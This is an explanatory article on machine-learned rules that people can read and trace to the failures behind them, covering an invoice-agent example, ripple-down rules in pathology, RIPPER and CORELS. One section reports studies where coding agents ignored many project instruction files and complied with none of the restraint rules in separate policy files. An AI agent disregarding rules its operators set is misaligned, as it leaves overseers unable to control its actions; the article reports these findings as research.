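# Learned rules that people can read, edit and trace to the failures behind them

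## What a rule with a recorded origin is

Most machine-learning systems store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. Afterwards, nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular lesson, or remove that lesson without affecting others. A smaller group of systems stores lessons as rules for what to do under given conditions, written in words or code that people can read. Some of these systems also record the failures that led to each rule, so anyone who disagrees with a rule can look up why it exists, then challenge, reword or delete it.

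Written rules are older than the current generation of AI. Early language-processing software ran mostly on hand-made patterns (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, *RuleChef*, 2026), and its main weakness was the labour of writing and maintaining them. Language models can now do much of that writing, which has revived interest in the design. The value of a rule's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it was derived from, is less settled. For many of the 2026 systems, the only evidence is a preprint by the people who built them.

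### Rule R17 and its record

Suppose a company uses an agent to check incoming invoices. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. This one reads the PDF, looks up the supplier in a register, checks the arithmetic, and accepts or rejects the invoice. The full log of the agent's inputs and actions on one invoice is that invoice's trace.

In early March the agent rejects three invoices: F1 from a Norwegian design studio, F2 from a Canadian software firm, and F3 from a Japanese parts maker. In all three traces, the agent found no domestic tax number and stopped there. That check makes sense for domestic suppliers, who have to quote a number, but these three suppliers have none. A clerk overturns the rejections, and the company adopts rule R17: do not reject a foreign supplier's invoice because it lacks a domestic tax number. R17 removes only that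 ground for rejection, so an invoice with the wrong total should still fail.

| Field | Entry for R17 | Question it lets a reader ask |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The register gives the supplier a foreign address, and the invoice has no domestic tax number | Which invoices does this touch? |
| Action | Do not reject on that ground; carry on with the remaining checks | What changes when the rule applies? |
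| Cited failures | F1, F2, F3, each with its trace and the clerk's correction | Why does the rule exist, and were those really mistakes? |
| Test results | 40 held-out invoices: R17 matched 6, and the clerk agreed with all 6 outcomes | Does it work on invoices nobody used to write it? |
| Author | A language model (draft), the clerk (final wording) | Who chose these words? |
| Approver | Head of accounts | Who let it into use, and had they the authority? |
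| Date | 14 March 2026 | What did law and company policy require at the time? |
| Scope | Supplier invoices only, not expense claims or credit notes | Is anyone using it where nobody meant it to apply? |
| Status | Active | Does it affect decisions today? |
| Change history | Version 1, no changes | Was it the same rule when it decided my invoice? |

The fourth row covers held-out cases, which the company keeps back from rule writing and uses only for testing. The row gives the number of cases as well as the success rate, which matters because six out of six is a perfect score on little evidence. RuleChef, the system that Kovács and colleagues built, stores each rule's precision (the share of its matches that are right) and its number of matches. It then discounts small samples with the Wilson lower bound, a formula for the lowest success rate that a sample of that size reasonably supports.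 For a perfect run of n matches, the bound at the usual 95% level is n / (n + 3.84), which is about 0.61 for R17's six matches. A rule that was right 95 times out of 100 gets about 0.89, so R17 would rank below it despite having made no mistakes.

Real systems keep parts of this record. The closest, which also checks invoices, is a Google Cloud framework described in *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). It saves each rule with the name of whoever approved it, the date, the cases it was designed for, and the related section of the company's written rulebook. Staff can use an "enabled" flag to switch a rule off without erasing its history.

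*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, gives a more general template. It models each stored item as a record with eight parts: its content, the authority that permits it to influence actions, its scope, whether and how it may change, its chain of sources, a handle for recovery, its type (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment), and a timestamp. Most of these have a counterpart in R17's table, but the recovery handle, which links an item to the decisions it influenced, does not. None of R17's ten fields lists the invoices the rule has affected. If the rule proves wrong, the company will need that list to know which payments to revisit. It can add an eleventh field or write "R17, version 1" into the trace of every invoice whose outcome the rule changes, but it has to set this up before the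 first invoice goes through.

### Where a rule can live

R17's effect depends on which part of the system reads it, so that effect could change completely even if the wording stayed the same.

In some systems, executable rules are the whole model. RuleChef uses a language model only during learning, to write rules and patch them after failures. After that, the rules normally run without it. Its experiments used regular expressions, patterns that match strings of characters. One of them finds case numbers in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights by looking for "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash, and two to four more digits. An invoice checker of this kind would be a list of rules like R17, with no language model at run time, and it would give no answer when none of the rules matched. In a RuleChef test on 200 customer questions to a bank, 126 learned rules covered 62.5%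 of the questions and were right on 97.6% of those, while the language model that had written the rules answered 98% of all the questions correctly.

Agent Gym puts its rules in a correction layer, which changes a model's output without changing the model. After the agent makes its decision, a separate program tests every rule's condition against the output. Where a rule matches, the program corrects the result and keeps the original beside it. The corrections come in three tiers. The first overwrites a field with a known value. The second uses a language model to work out new values for particular fields. When an agent stopped too early, for instance by rejecting a document it should have kept checking, the third has a language model resume the work from that point. R17 would need this third tier. The evidence for the design is a working open-source implementation, with no measured gain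 in accuracy.

The remaining option is to put R17 into the agent's prompt, the text a language model reads before it answers. This option takes the least work, and many coding agents already do something similar by loading a file of project instructions at the start of each session.

If R17 is an executable rule, a program checks its condition on each invoice and takes the action whenever both halves are true. The program cannot skip the action because of other considerations. If R17 is part of a prompt, the model generates its answer based on the rule, the invoice, the other instructions and its training. R17 makes some answers more likely, but no component checks whether its condition holds or whether the answer follows it.

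The guarantee for executable rules has limits, though. Agent Gym lets at most one rule fire per scope, so one matching rule can block another, and a case with a bad enough compliance score never reaches the correction stage. If a language model has already misread a foreign supplier's address as domestic, R17 does not fire. When R17 does match, a language model still has to finish the remaining checks. A rule with a badly written condition will also fire on every case that wrongly meets it. One RuleChef pattern for quantities was right on both matches it made during development, but did very badly on the test set because it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03.

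Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often coding agents follow the instruction files in real software projects. They had a language model write a small checking script for each instruction, then ran the scripts on code changes that agents had later made. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% every time, 37.3% never, and 8.3% some of the time. The median instruction was checked against only three code changes, but among instructions with five or more, 86.2% were still either always or never followed. When the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% worked correctly. Some errors made the scripts too strict, but scripts also generally reported success when there was nothing to check, which made agents look more compliant. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though these errors less easily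 explain the broader finding that a large share of written instructions had no visible effect.

The only direct comparison available is second-hand. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites results for ContextCov, a system that turns such instruction files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone.

A rule can also fail because the model never reads it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on projects that kept their rules in a separate policy file. Without a reminder, the agents opened that file in 12 of 347 runs. Every agent had 0% compliance with rules that required restraint rather than an extra step, though some of the samples were small, and 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. Pasting R17 into the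 prompt is more reliable than storing it in a file and trusting the agent to look there.

People still use prompts because many conditions are hard to write as code. In RuleChef's tests on court decisions, the learned patterns beat direct prompting on dates, quantities and reference numbers, which have a regular form, but did worse on people, places and organisations, which have to be identified by meaning. R17's condition is easy to code because it needs one field from a register and one from the invoice, so there is little reason to leave it to a model's discretion. A rule such as "query invoices that seem to bill for work we never ordered" would be harder to code.

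### What a citation can mean

R17's record cites F1, F2 and F3. People use "cite" for at least four relations between a rule and a case, and a record that doesn't distinguish between them will mislead anyone who relies on it.

F1, F2 and F3 are the cases that prompted the rule. They explain why someone wrote it. (When a system keeps such a case in order to check later changes against it, the usual name is a cornerstone case.)

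R17 covers a much larger set of cases, namely every invoice that meets its condition, including thousands that nobody has looked at. Before a person approves a rule, Agent Gym samples this set by running the proposed condition over stored cases. It reports whether the case under review matches and which other cases do and do not match. It calls the unintended matches collateral. For R17, a collateral match might be an invoice from a foreign manufacturer with a domestic branch. The register lists the manufacturer's foreign address, but the manufacturer has a domestic tax number and should quote it.

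R17 was tested on the 40 held-out invoices. Systems choose their test cases differently, which affects what a record means. RuleChef always puts a user's explicit corrections in the portion of the data that the language model learns from, and uses a separate portion to decide whether to accept a new rule. Agent Gym tests a rule on a sample that always includes the case that gave rise to it. Both procedures are sensible, but "checked against 20 cases" is weaker evidence in Agent Gym, since one of the 20 was bound to come out right.

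The evidence the agent consults when it applies a rule is separate from the rule's recorded origin. In June an invoice arrives from a Swiss supplier. The agent reads the invoice, finds the foreign address in the register, and applies R17. The invoice and the register entry support the decision, so they belong in the trace of that invoice. If the company's software prints "accepted under R17 (F1, F2, F3)" next to the decision, a reader could easily mistake F1, F2 and F3, which are three old invoices, for evidence about the Swiss firm.

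Suppose an auditor discovers that F2's supplier did have a domestic branch, so the original rejection was right. One of the three reasons for writing R17 no longer holds, but the rule still covers the same invoices because its condition has not changed. The six successes among the held-out invoices stand, although somebody should check whether any of those suppliers also had a branch. The June decision depends on what the register records about the Swiss supplier, not on F2. The auditor could not work any of this out from a bare list of case numbers.

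### How common such records are

Ding and colleagues offer the broadest count so far. They assembled 435 works on persistent agent memory and related subjects, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and labelled each by the properties of stored information that it deals with. They gave 153 works (35%) the provenance label, though a work can carry several labels. A labelled work may be a benchmark, a survey or an attack rather than a working system, so the figure does not mean that a third of agents keep track of where their rules came from. The labels are also only moderately reliable. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed with the first on 74% of the labels for these properties, with a kappa of 0.44 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce).

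Recoverability is in a worse state. The survey defines it as whether one can roll back stored information, what was derived from it and the decisions it affected. Only 27 of the 435 works expose any mechanism for doing so. That count is rough, since the two coders agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked, but no plausible relabelling would close the gap with the 269 works that deal with retrieving stored information. The survey's search also deliberately targeted work on rollback, deletion and authority, so the sample probably overrepresents such work. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information goes bad, or what resources it takes.

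The survey also identifies a common way for provenance to be lost. Agents with long memories save space by condensing many stored items into summaries, and the usual methods drop the sources. An agent that condensed R17 and its neighbours might produce the note "foreign suppliers are exempt from tax checks". This derived rule is broader than anything the clerk wrote or the head of accounts approved, and nobody could trace it back to F1, F2 or F3.

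## Adding a rule by hand for each failure

The earliest full design for storing a rule with the failure behind it appears to be ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and R. Jansen published in 1988. They devised it for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. When the system gets a case wrong, a specialist writes a rule by hand, and the system stores the case with that rule.

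### The maintenance of GARVAN-ES1

The method grew out of problems with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system in Sydney that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) notes that it was among the first four medical expert systems in routine use and was maintained by its developers from 1984 until at least 1989. When the system misinterpreted a report, the developers added that case to a database and changed the rules until the interpretation was correct. They then reran all the stored cases, which were the original cornerstone cases, to check whether the change had made any earlier answer wrong.

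Maintainers could use the database to detect damage from a rule change, but not to prevent it. In a conventional rule base, one rule can interact with many others, so a change that fixes today's report may alter the comment on a report from last year. The maintainer then has to repair a second rule and run the cases again. As the rule base grows, each addition takes longer.

Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to the way experts explain themselves. In their experience, experts never report how they reached a decision, but argue that it is correct. The argument varies with the context. It is accurate and adequate there, but problems start when an engineer treats it as a general truth. A clerk who says "but this supplier is foreign" has given a good reason for treating the Norwegian studio's invoice differently from a domestic one, but not a complete policy on tax numbers. Ripple-down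 rules therefore tie each reason to the comparison that produced it.

### How an expert adds an exception

Suppose the invoice company had built its checker this way. The simplest form of the method gives one conclusion per case, so R17's instruction to carry on with the remaining checks has to become "accept". After a few months, part of the rule base might look like this:

| Rule | Position in the tree | Condition | Conclusion | Cornerstone case |
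|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Start | Always true | Accept | None |
| R5 | Exception to R0 | No domestic tax number | Reject | D1, a domestic caterer |
| R9 | Tested only if R5 is false | Total does not match the items | Reject | D2, a domestic printer |
| R17 | Exception to R5 | Foreign address in the register | Accept | F1, the Norwegian design studio |
| R23 | Exception to R17 | Domestic branch in the register | Reject | G1, a German manufacturer |

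The program starts at R0 and tests R5. If R5 is true, the program goes to R5's exception, R17. Otherwise, it goes to R9. The last true rule on the path decides the outcome.

R23 is the newest rule. When G1 arrived, R0, R5 and R17 were all true, so the program accepted the invoice. The clerk disagreed, because the manufacturer has a domestic branch and should have quoted a domestic tax number. The program displayed G1 beside F1, the cornerstone case of R17, and listed the differences: a German address instead of a Norwegian one, machinery instead of design work, and a domestic branch where F1 had none. The clerk picked the domestic branch, and the program made that the condition of R23, attached R23 beneath R17, and stored G1 with the new rule.

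The clerk did not have to read the other rules or decide where the new one belonged, and R17 kept its original wording. In the purest form of the method, according to Richards, people make corrections only by adding rules, never by changing or deleting them.

With this procedure, the clerk would also have written R17 as soon as F1 failed, provided they chose "foreign address" from the list of differences. The Canadian and Japanese invoices, F2 and F3, would then have passed. If the clerk had instead chosen "Norwegian address", which separates F1 from the domestic caterer equally well, F2 and F3 would each have failed and needed another rule.

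### Which invoices R23 can disturb

The program tests R23 only when R17 is true. Adding R23 therefore cannot affect any invoice that ended at R0, R5 or R9, whether or not anybody stored it. It doesn't affect F1 either, because the clerk had to choose a condition that F1 does not meet.

The other invoices that R17 has accepted have no such protection. If the register lists a domestic branch for the Japanese parts maker, R23 will reject an invoice like F3, and the program will not ask the clerk whether that is right, because F3 never prompted a rule and so is not a cornerstone case. R23 could also wrongly reject future invoices, since a foreign supplier may have closed its branch last year while the register still lists it.

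A new rule can even undo an earlier success unnoticed, because the program doesn't store cases it handled correctly. If G1 had arrived in February, before R17 existed, R5 would have correctly rejected it. Nobody would have written a rule, so the program would not have stored G1. In March, R17 would have reversed the outcome for identical invoices, and no cornerstone case would have revealed the mistake.

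*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* later described an attempt to make such a system recognise when a case was beyond its competence and ask for help. Richards describes one technique, which keeps a profile of the permissible values for each conclusion and warns the pathologist when a case falls outside it. The technique needed filters to suppress pointless warnings, such as one about a male patient's ovulatory status. An invoice checker with these profiles could have flagged G1 on arrival if R17 had never accepted a supplier with a domestic branch. It could not flag the closed branch unless the register recorded closures.

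### Several conclusions at once

The tree above has a serious fault. If a foreign supplier's invoice has no domestic tax number and the wrong total, R5 and R17 are both true, so the program accepts the invoice without testing R9, the arithmetic rule. The clerk can fix this by adding a copy of R9 beneath R17, but other exceptions that end in acceptance will need copies too.

A later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, allows several conclusions for one case. The program tests all the top-level rules, then the exceptions to each rule that was true, and so on down, and every path can contribute a conclusion. R5 and R9 are now both at the top level, and R17 becomes a stopping rule, which has an empty conclusion and only cancels the rejection from R5. If the total is wrong, R9 still rejects the invoice, as the clerk intended.

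This extra freedom requires more checking. A new rule at the top level could match any stored case, so the expert has to distinguish the new case from all the cornerstone cases that should not receive its conclusion. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, explain why one condition may not be enough. Suppose invoice H1 is for €40,000, payable to a new bank account, and the clerk wants to hold payment until someone has phoned the supplier. F1 was also for a large sum, but payable to the usual account, and D2 was for a small sum payable to a new account.

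The program first shows H1 beside F1, and the clerk picks "new bank account". That removes F1 and every other stored case without a new account from the comparison. D2 still matches, so the program shows it next, and the clerk adds "over €10,000". This continues until the rule matches no stored case that should have a different outcome. The rule may still match an old invoice that also needed a phone call. The program then stores H1 with the new rule and with any other rules that handled it correctly, so that it also checks later exceptions to those rules against H1.

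This could have become tedious as cases accumulated. To find out, Kang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a second rule base, which a learning algorithm had built from the complete data. This rule base supplied the right answers and the reasons for them. The researchers used data on chess, tic-tac-toe and GARVAN-ES1's own domain, presented each set in nine random orders, and kept the last quarter for testing. They also put every new rule at the top level, where it had to be checked against the most stored cases.

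An expert had to look at two to six stored cases per rule on average, excluding a simulated expert that chose conditions at random. The number rose as the rule base grew, reaching about seven for the less capable experts on the GARVAN-ES1 data. The random expert never needed more than 19. Error rates on new cases were similar to those of rules an algorithm learned directly from the data, though the algorithm did slightly better once it had seen many cases. The team compared the results by eye and ran no statistical tests.

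In the same simulations, both versions made some errors on cases they had already seen, including cases they had previously got right, but the error rate was always well below the rate on new cases. The cornerstone cases therefore gave substantial protection. *Ripple Down Rules*, a summary on Compton's website, describes the method as making each change without degrading the system's previous competence, which is too strong if it means that no earlier answer ever changes.

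### Long use in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives its history. A trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but 200 of them after the system went into daily service. PEIRS commented on roughly 100 of the laboratory's approximately 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it because its new information system could not send cases to PEIRS and receive comments back.

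Some of the people behind PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells a version that can give several conclusions at once. According to the same account, the company's customers use more than 800 rule bases, the largest of which has about 16,000 rules. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Writing the rules took about 28 hours in the first year and ten or fewer in each later year. That comes to at most 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the median.

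Compton, Peters and colleagues, in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, used the company's logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and that they added them quickly regardless of the size or age of the rule base. This is unusually good evidence on maintenance, since it comes from specialists doing their normal work. But the company collected the data, the method's inventor helped to analyse it, and *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses that Compton has a small shareholding in the company. The quoted minute or two also leaves out much of the expert's work, because a pathologist has to read the report, notice the mistake and find a feature that explains it before opening the rule editor.

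None of these figures is an error rate. According to the account of industrial use, customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation, which shows how much laboratories trust the comments. Skipping validation also makes it harder to learn from failures. With PEIRS, a pathologist could catch mistakes before a report went out, but an unchecked report can prompt a new rule only if somebody notices the error later.

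Richards does give accuracy figures for other uses. An email assistant sorted messages with 95% to 99% accuracy during a user trial, and a system that picked out favourable remarks about earlier work in scientific papers had a precision of at least 74% on new texts. Neither result is much evidence about pathology. Pathology may be a favourable setting, since Compton, Edwards and colleagues observed in *Ripple down rules* (1992) that medical expert systems seemed to be most successful at interpreting laboratory data.

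*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a test outside the original group, at IBM Research, although a developer of PEIRS had introduced the method there. IBM's researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like. Adoption has still depended heavily on people with previous experience of the method, who had promoted it in all but one of the industrial applications the paper lists.

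### Repetition, order and depth

Local corrections can produce redundant rules. Allowing several conclusions removes the need to copy R9, but the expert may have to repeat a correction instead, because if two paths lead to the same wrong conclusion, both must be blocked. Richards reports that commercial versions add the second correction automatically. In earlier simulations that Kang and colleagues cite, hand-corrected rule bases were about as large as those from C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, and about twice as large as those from Induct, which generates ripple-down rules from data.

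The order of cases also matters, because it determines which comparisons the expert sees and which cases the system stores. Across the nine random orders, results varied more for the single-conclusion version than for the multiple-conclusion version. Kang and colleagues suggest that checking against many stored cases makes a rule base less sensitive to order.

Exceptions also become harder to read as a tree deepens. R23 contains only the words "domestic branch in the register", but its full condition is that the invoice has no domestic tax number and the supplier has a foreign address and a domestic branch. A rule reached through an "if not" link also depends on earlier conditions being false. Most versions of the software let users browse the tree, and Richards says corrections usually go only two or three rules deep. The method is quick because the expert can add a rule without reading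 the others, but an auditor who wants to know the company's policy on foreign suppliers has to read R17 together with all its exceptions.

The ban on editing makes this worse. R17's change history would still show "Version 1, no changes" after R23 had stopped it from applying to a whole class of suppliers. If the law changed and every foreign supplier needed a domestic number, the clerk would have to add an exception that always cancelled R17, leaving the obsolete rule in place. Richards describes experiments combining expert knowledge with machine learning in which deleting and pruning rules was very effective when conditions changed over time. Commercial systems allow occasional edits, but these are generally avoided because they can create new maintenance problems.

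### Reasons made up for the occasion

When the clerk chose "domestic branch", the program recorded a reason for rejecting G1. But the clerk may have stopped at the invoice because of an old dispute with that manufacturer, and thought of the branch only when the program asked for a difference. The recorded reason may therefore have played no part in the decision, and the procedure cannot detect this.

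Compton replies that experts only ever justify their conclusions in a context, which was the lesson of GARVAN-ES1. On this view, it is pointless to wait for the expert's true reasoning and more sensible to collect justifications one case at a time. With ripple-down rules, the expert only has to give a feature that separates two cases, and the system applies that feature only where the comparison arose.

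This is a good answer to the charge that the method misreports the expert's thinking, because the method does not need an accurate report. But the expert can still pick the wrong feature. "Sells machinery" would also have separated the German manufacturer from the Norwegian design studio, and the program would have accepted it. R23 would then have rejected every foreign machinery supplier without a domestic tax number. The simulations show the same weakness. The random expert's rules passed the same check against cornerstone cases as the other experts' rules, but it was the only simulated expert whose error rates Kang and colleagues did not consider reasonable.

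Compton's reply rests on the idea that people construct knowledge to fit the situation they are in, which is part of a wider theory called situated cognition. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* discusses ripple-down rules as one response to that theory and argues that an experiment is still needed to test how effective they are as a response. The laboratory logs cannot settle this, because quick rule writing is also compatible with other accounts of expertise. If Compton is right, R17's record should present the clerk's reason as an argument for the rule, not as an account of how the clerk reached the decision. A later reader can then test that argument against F1 and other invoices.

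## Inducing readable rules by algorithm

With ripple-down rules, a person picks the feature that separates a failure from an earlier case, whereas a rule-induction algorithm picks features by counting. The algorithm needs a batch of cases that people have labelled with the right answer, and searches for conditions that fit those labels. Researchers still use the classic methods, which are decades older than rule writing by language models.

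### Covering the cases one rule at a time

Suppose the company gives an algorithm ten invoices that the clerk has checked, and wants rules that pick out the ones to reject.

| Invoice | Supplier's address | Domestic tax number | Total matches items | Clerk's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Domestic | None | Yes | Reject |
| D2 | Domestic | Given | No | Reject |
| D3 | Domestic | None | Yes | Reject |
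| D4 | Domestic | None | Yes | Reject |
| D5 | Domestic | Given | Yes | Accept |
| D6 | Domestic | Given | Yes | Accept |
| F1 | Foreign | None | Yes | Accept |
| F2 | Foreign | None | Yes | Accept |
| F3 | Foreign | None | Yes | Accept |
| F4 | Foreign | None | No | Reject |

Sequential covering, also known as separate-and-conquer, learns one rule, removes the cases it covers, and starts again on the rest. In an example with five invoices to reject and five to accept, the first rule begins with no conditions, so it covers all ten. The algorithm then tries each possible condition. "No domestic tax number" covers four invoices to reject and three to accept, "domestic address" covers four and two, and "total does not match" covers two and none.

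Many algorithms choose among candidate conditions using a score called information gain. If a rule matches p₀ wanted and n₀ unwanted cases before a condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ after, the gain is p₁ × [log₂(p₁/(p₁+n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀+n₀))]. The score is higher for conditions that keep many wanted cases and exclude unwanted ones. The three conditions here score 0.77, 1.66 and 2.00, so the algorithm adds the highest-scoring one, "wrong total". The resulting rule matches no accepted invoices, so it needs no further conditions. The algorithm then removes the invoices the rule matches, D2 and F4.

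Among the remaining eight invoices, "domestic address" scores best. It still matches D5 and D6, so the algorithm adds "no domestic tax number". The second rule covers D1, D3 and D4, which leaves nothing to reject. The result is two rules and a default:

- Reject if the total does not match the items.
- Reject if the supplier has a domestic address and the invoice has no domestic tax number.
- Otherwise accept.

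These rules treat F1, F2 and F3 correctly without any counterpart to R17. The second rule contains the words "domestic address" because of these three foreign invoices. Without them in the table, the same procedure starts with "reject if there is no domestic tax number", the mistake the company made in March. But if the algorithm records only the cases that each rule covers, its record for the second rule will list D1, D3 and D4 and omit the foreign invoices. To preserve the connection, the company would also have to store the cases that each condition excluded.

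A rule that fits its training cases perfectly may also fit the mistakes in them. Suppose the clerk once mistakenly accepted a domestic invoice for €60 with no tax number. The algorithm would keep growing the second rule until it excluded that invoice, perhaps by adding "over €100". RIPPER, the algorithm Cohen introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995), deals with this by pruning. It grows each rule on two-thirds of the remaining cases and prunes it using the other third. It tries deleting conditions from the end of the rule, and keeps the deletion that most improves (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of wanted and unwanted cases that the rule covers in that third.

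Ten invoices are too few to split, so this example assumes a larger batch. If the rule with the €100 condition covers three rejected invoices and one accepted invoice in the pruning set, it scores 0.5. If the shorter rule covers seven rejected invoices and one accepted invoice, it scores 0.75, so the algorithm removes the condition. Cohen chose this formula after finding that an earlier one scored a rule with 2,000 right and 1,000 wrong higher than a rule with 1,000 right and one wrong.

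### When another rule costs more than it saves

RIPPER also needs a criterion for when to stop adding rules. It uses description length, the number of bits needed to state the rules and list their errors. For example, a message giving the clerk's decisions to someone who already has the invoices could consist of some rules and a list of the invoices on which they fail. Naming one invoice out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a rule takes 20 bits to state and corrects five errors, it shortens the message by 30 bits. If it corrects only one, it makes the message 10 bits longer, so it is better to leave that invoice on the list of errors.

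Description length therefore favours short rule sets. Each added condition also lengthens a rule's description, as does a larger set of conditions to choose from. RIPPER recalculates the total description length after each new rule and stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far. It then checks the rules from newest to oldest and deletes any whose removal shortens the description. RIMRULE, in which a language model writes the rules, also selects them by description length. This test discards the kind of rule that corrects one rare failure, which is a drawback for a company that wants to learn from individual failures.

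Cohen compared RIPPER with C4.5rules, then a leading rule learner, on 37 benchmark problems. A version of RIPPER that revised its rules twice had lower error on 21 problems, higher error on 15 and the same error on one. RIPPER processed 500,000 noisy examples in 61 minutes, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need about 79 years. These results are old, but *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) still described RIPPER as hard to beat among rule learners for both accuracy and simplicity.

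### Proving that a rule list is optimal

Sequential covering makes the best available choice at each step, so it can miss a better combination of rules. CORELS, the subject of work by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, instead looks for the best complete rule list. A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements in which the first match decides the outcome. CORELS minimises

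R = ℓ + λK

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a penalty that the user chooses. With λ = 0.01, three rules with 10% error score 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Six rules with 8% error score 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. The shorter list wins because the three extra rules add 0.03 in penalties and remove only 0.02 in errors.

There are too many possible lists to score one by one, but CORELS can eliminate most of them in groups. If the first few rules get a case wrong, no later rule can correct it. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.13, and another list begins with two rules that misclassify 12% of the cases. Any list that begins with those two rules must score at least 0.14 (0.12 for the errors plus 0.02 for the two rules), so CORELS discards them all. Once it has examined or eliminated every possible list, it has proved that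 the best one found is optimal. In its developers' experiments, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and completed the proof in about ten minutes.

The proof covers one training set, one set of candidate conditions and one penalty. At a penalty of λ = 0.005, the six-rule list above would win, 0.11 to 0.115. CORELS chooses among conditions prepared in advance, so if "domestic branch" is not among them, the proof doesn't cover lists that use it. The proof also doesn't show that the labels are right, that the list will do well on new invoices, or that no very different list fits the data almost as well. Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists are predictive models, not causal ones. The objective also treats all errors alike, so paying a fraudulent invoice would count the same as delaying a genuine one.

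Another of their theorems shows a large difference between this approach and ripple-down rules. Each rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the training cases, which means at least ten of 1,000 invoices when the penalty λ is 0.01. If the only foreign invoices were F1, F2 and F3, no optimal list could contain a rule that applied only to them. CORELS can report which training cases each rule decided, but it cannot trace a rule to a failure, because it does not build a list by repairing a previous one.

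### Why one line of a list can mislead

The following list also gets all ten invoices right:

1. If the total does not match the items, reject.
2. Else if the supplier has a foreign address, accept.
3. Else if there is no domestic tax number, reject.
4. Else accept.

As in a ripple-down tree, each rule also depends on those before it, so line 3 applies only if the total matches and the address is domestic. Someone who reads only line 3 would wrongly expect the company to reject F1. If a manager deletes line 2, line 3 will reject F1, F2 and F3, although its wording has not changed. Swapping lines 1 and 2 would make the program accept F4 despite its wrong total. A record for line 3 therefore needs the rule's full condition, or at least its position and the version of the list it belonged to.

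In an unordered rule set, the program tests every rule independently. The two rejection rules that sequential covering produced form such a set. Because both reach the same conclusion, each can be read alone, and an invoice that one rejects is still rejected if the other is deleted. When rules with different conclusions match the same case, the program has to resolve the conflict. *SCARI* (2021) describes unordered sets as combining the results of all matching rules. A preprint by Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, lists several options, including taking a majority vote and following the most accurate rule. With a vote, deleting one rule can reverse the outcome even if the other matching rules stay the same. When there are more than two classes, RIPPER partly avoids such conflicts by learning rules for the classes in order,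 starting with the rarest, which makes the result partly a list.

Both designs need a default for cases that no rule matches, and the default may decide most cases. Antony and colleagues found that RIPPER's rules covered an average of only 31% of test cases across 12 data sets, partly because RIPPER deliberately writes no rules for the most common class. In the invoice example, the default accepts five of the ten invoices, including F1, F2 and F3. The only explanation for those decisions is that no reason for rejection applied. That is reasonable for a supplier who is getting paid, but a similar explanation would be poor if the default were to reject.

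### Accuracy against opaque models

Angelino and colleagues found that simple CORELS lists were about as accurate at predicting reoffending as two opaque alternatives, the proprietary risk tool COMPAS and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They used data on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. One list had three rules, which predicted reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

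That result does not carry over to all data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) still describes boosted trees, which add together many small trees, as the most accurate choice for most tabular data, though it relies on surveys from 2022. In the comparison by Antony and colleagues, the accuracy of DefragTrees, a method for simplifying tree ensembles, differed from that of random forests by more than 10%. Its rules were not especially easy to read either, since at least one rule had eight or more conditions in seven of the 12 data sets.

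Rule extraction derives rules from an opaque model after it has been trained, with the aim of keeping some of its accuracy. *RCProb* (2026) compares two extraction methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with recall (the share of wanted cases that the rules find). Among six data sets in its results for boosted trees, the newer method used 39% to 53% fewer rules than the older one on five and the same number on the sixth. Its average F1 across classes was at most 0.025 lower, and on two data sets it was higher. A rule set can therefore be roughly halved with little loss in F1, but the comparison does not measure how much accuracy either set of extracted rules lost relative to the original model.

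A broader preprint by Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested 12 readable stand-ins for random forests on 67 data sets. The inTrees method had the strongest overall results for classification, ART gave the most compact models, and others came closest to using the same variables as the forest. Using the same variables matters because a stand-in can closely reproduce a forest's predictions while relying on different ones, which would make it a misleading account of how the forest reached its decisions.

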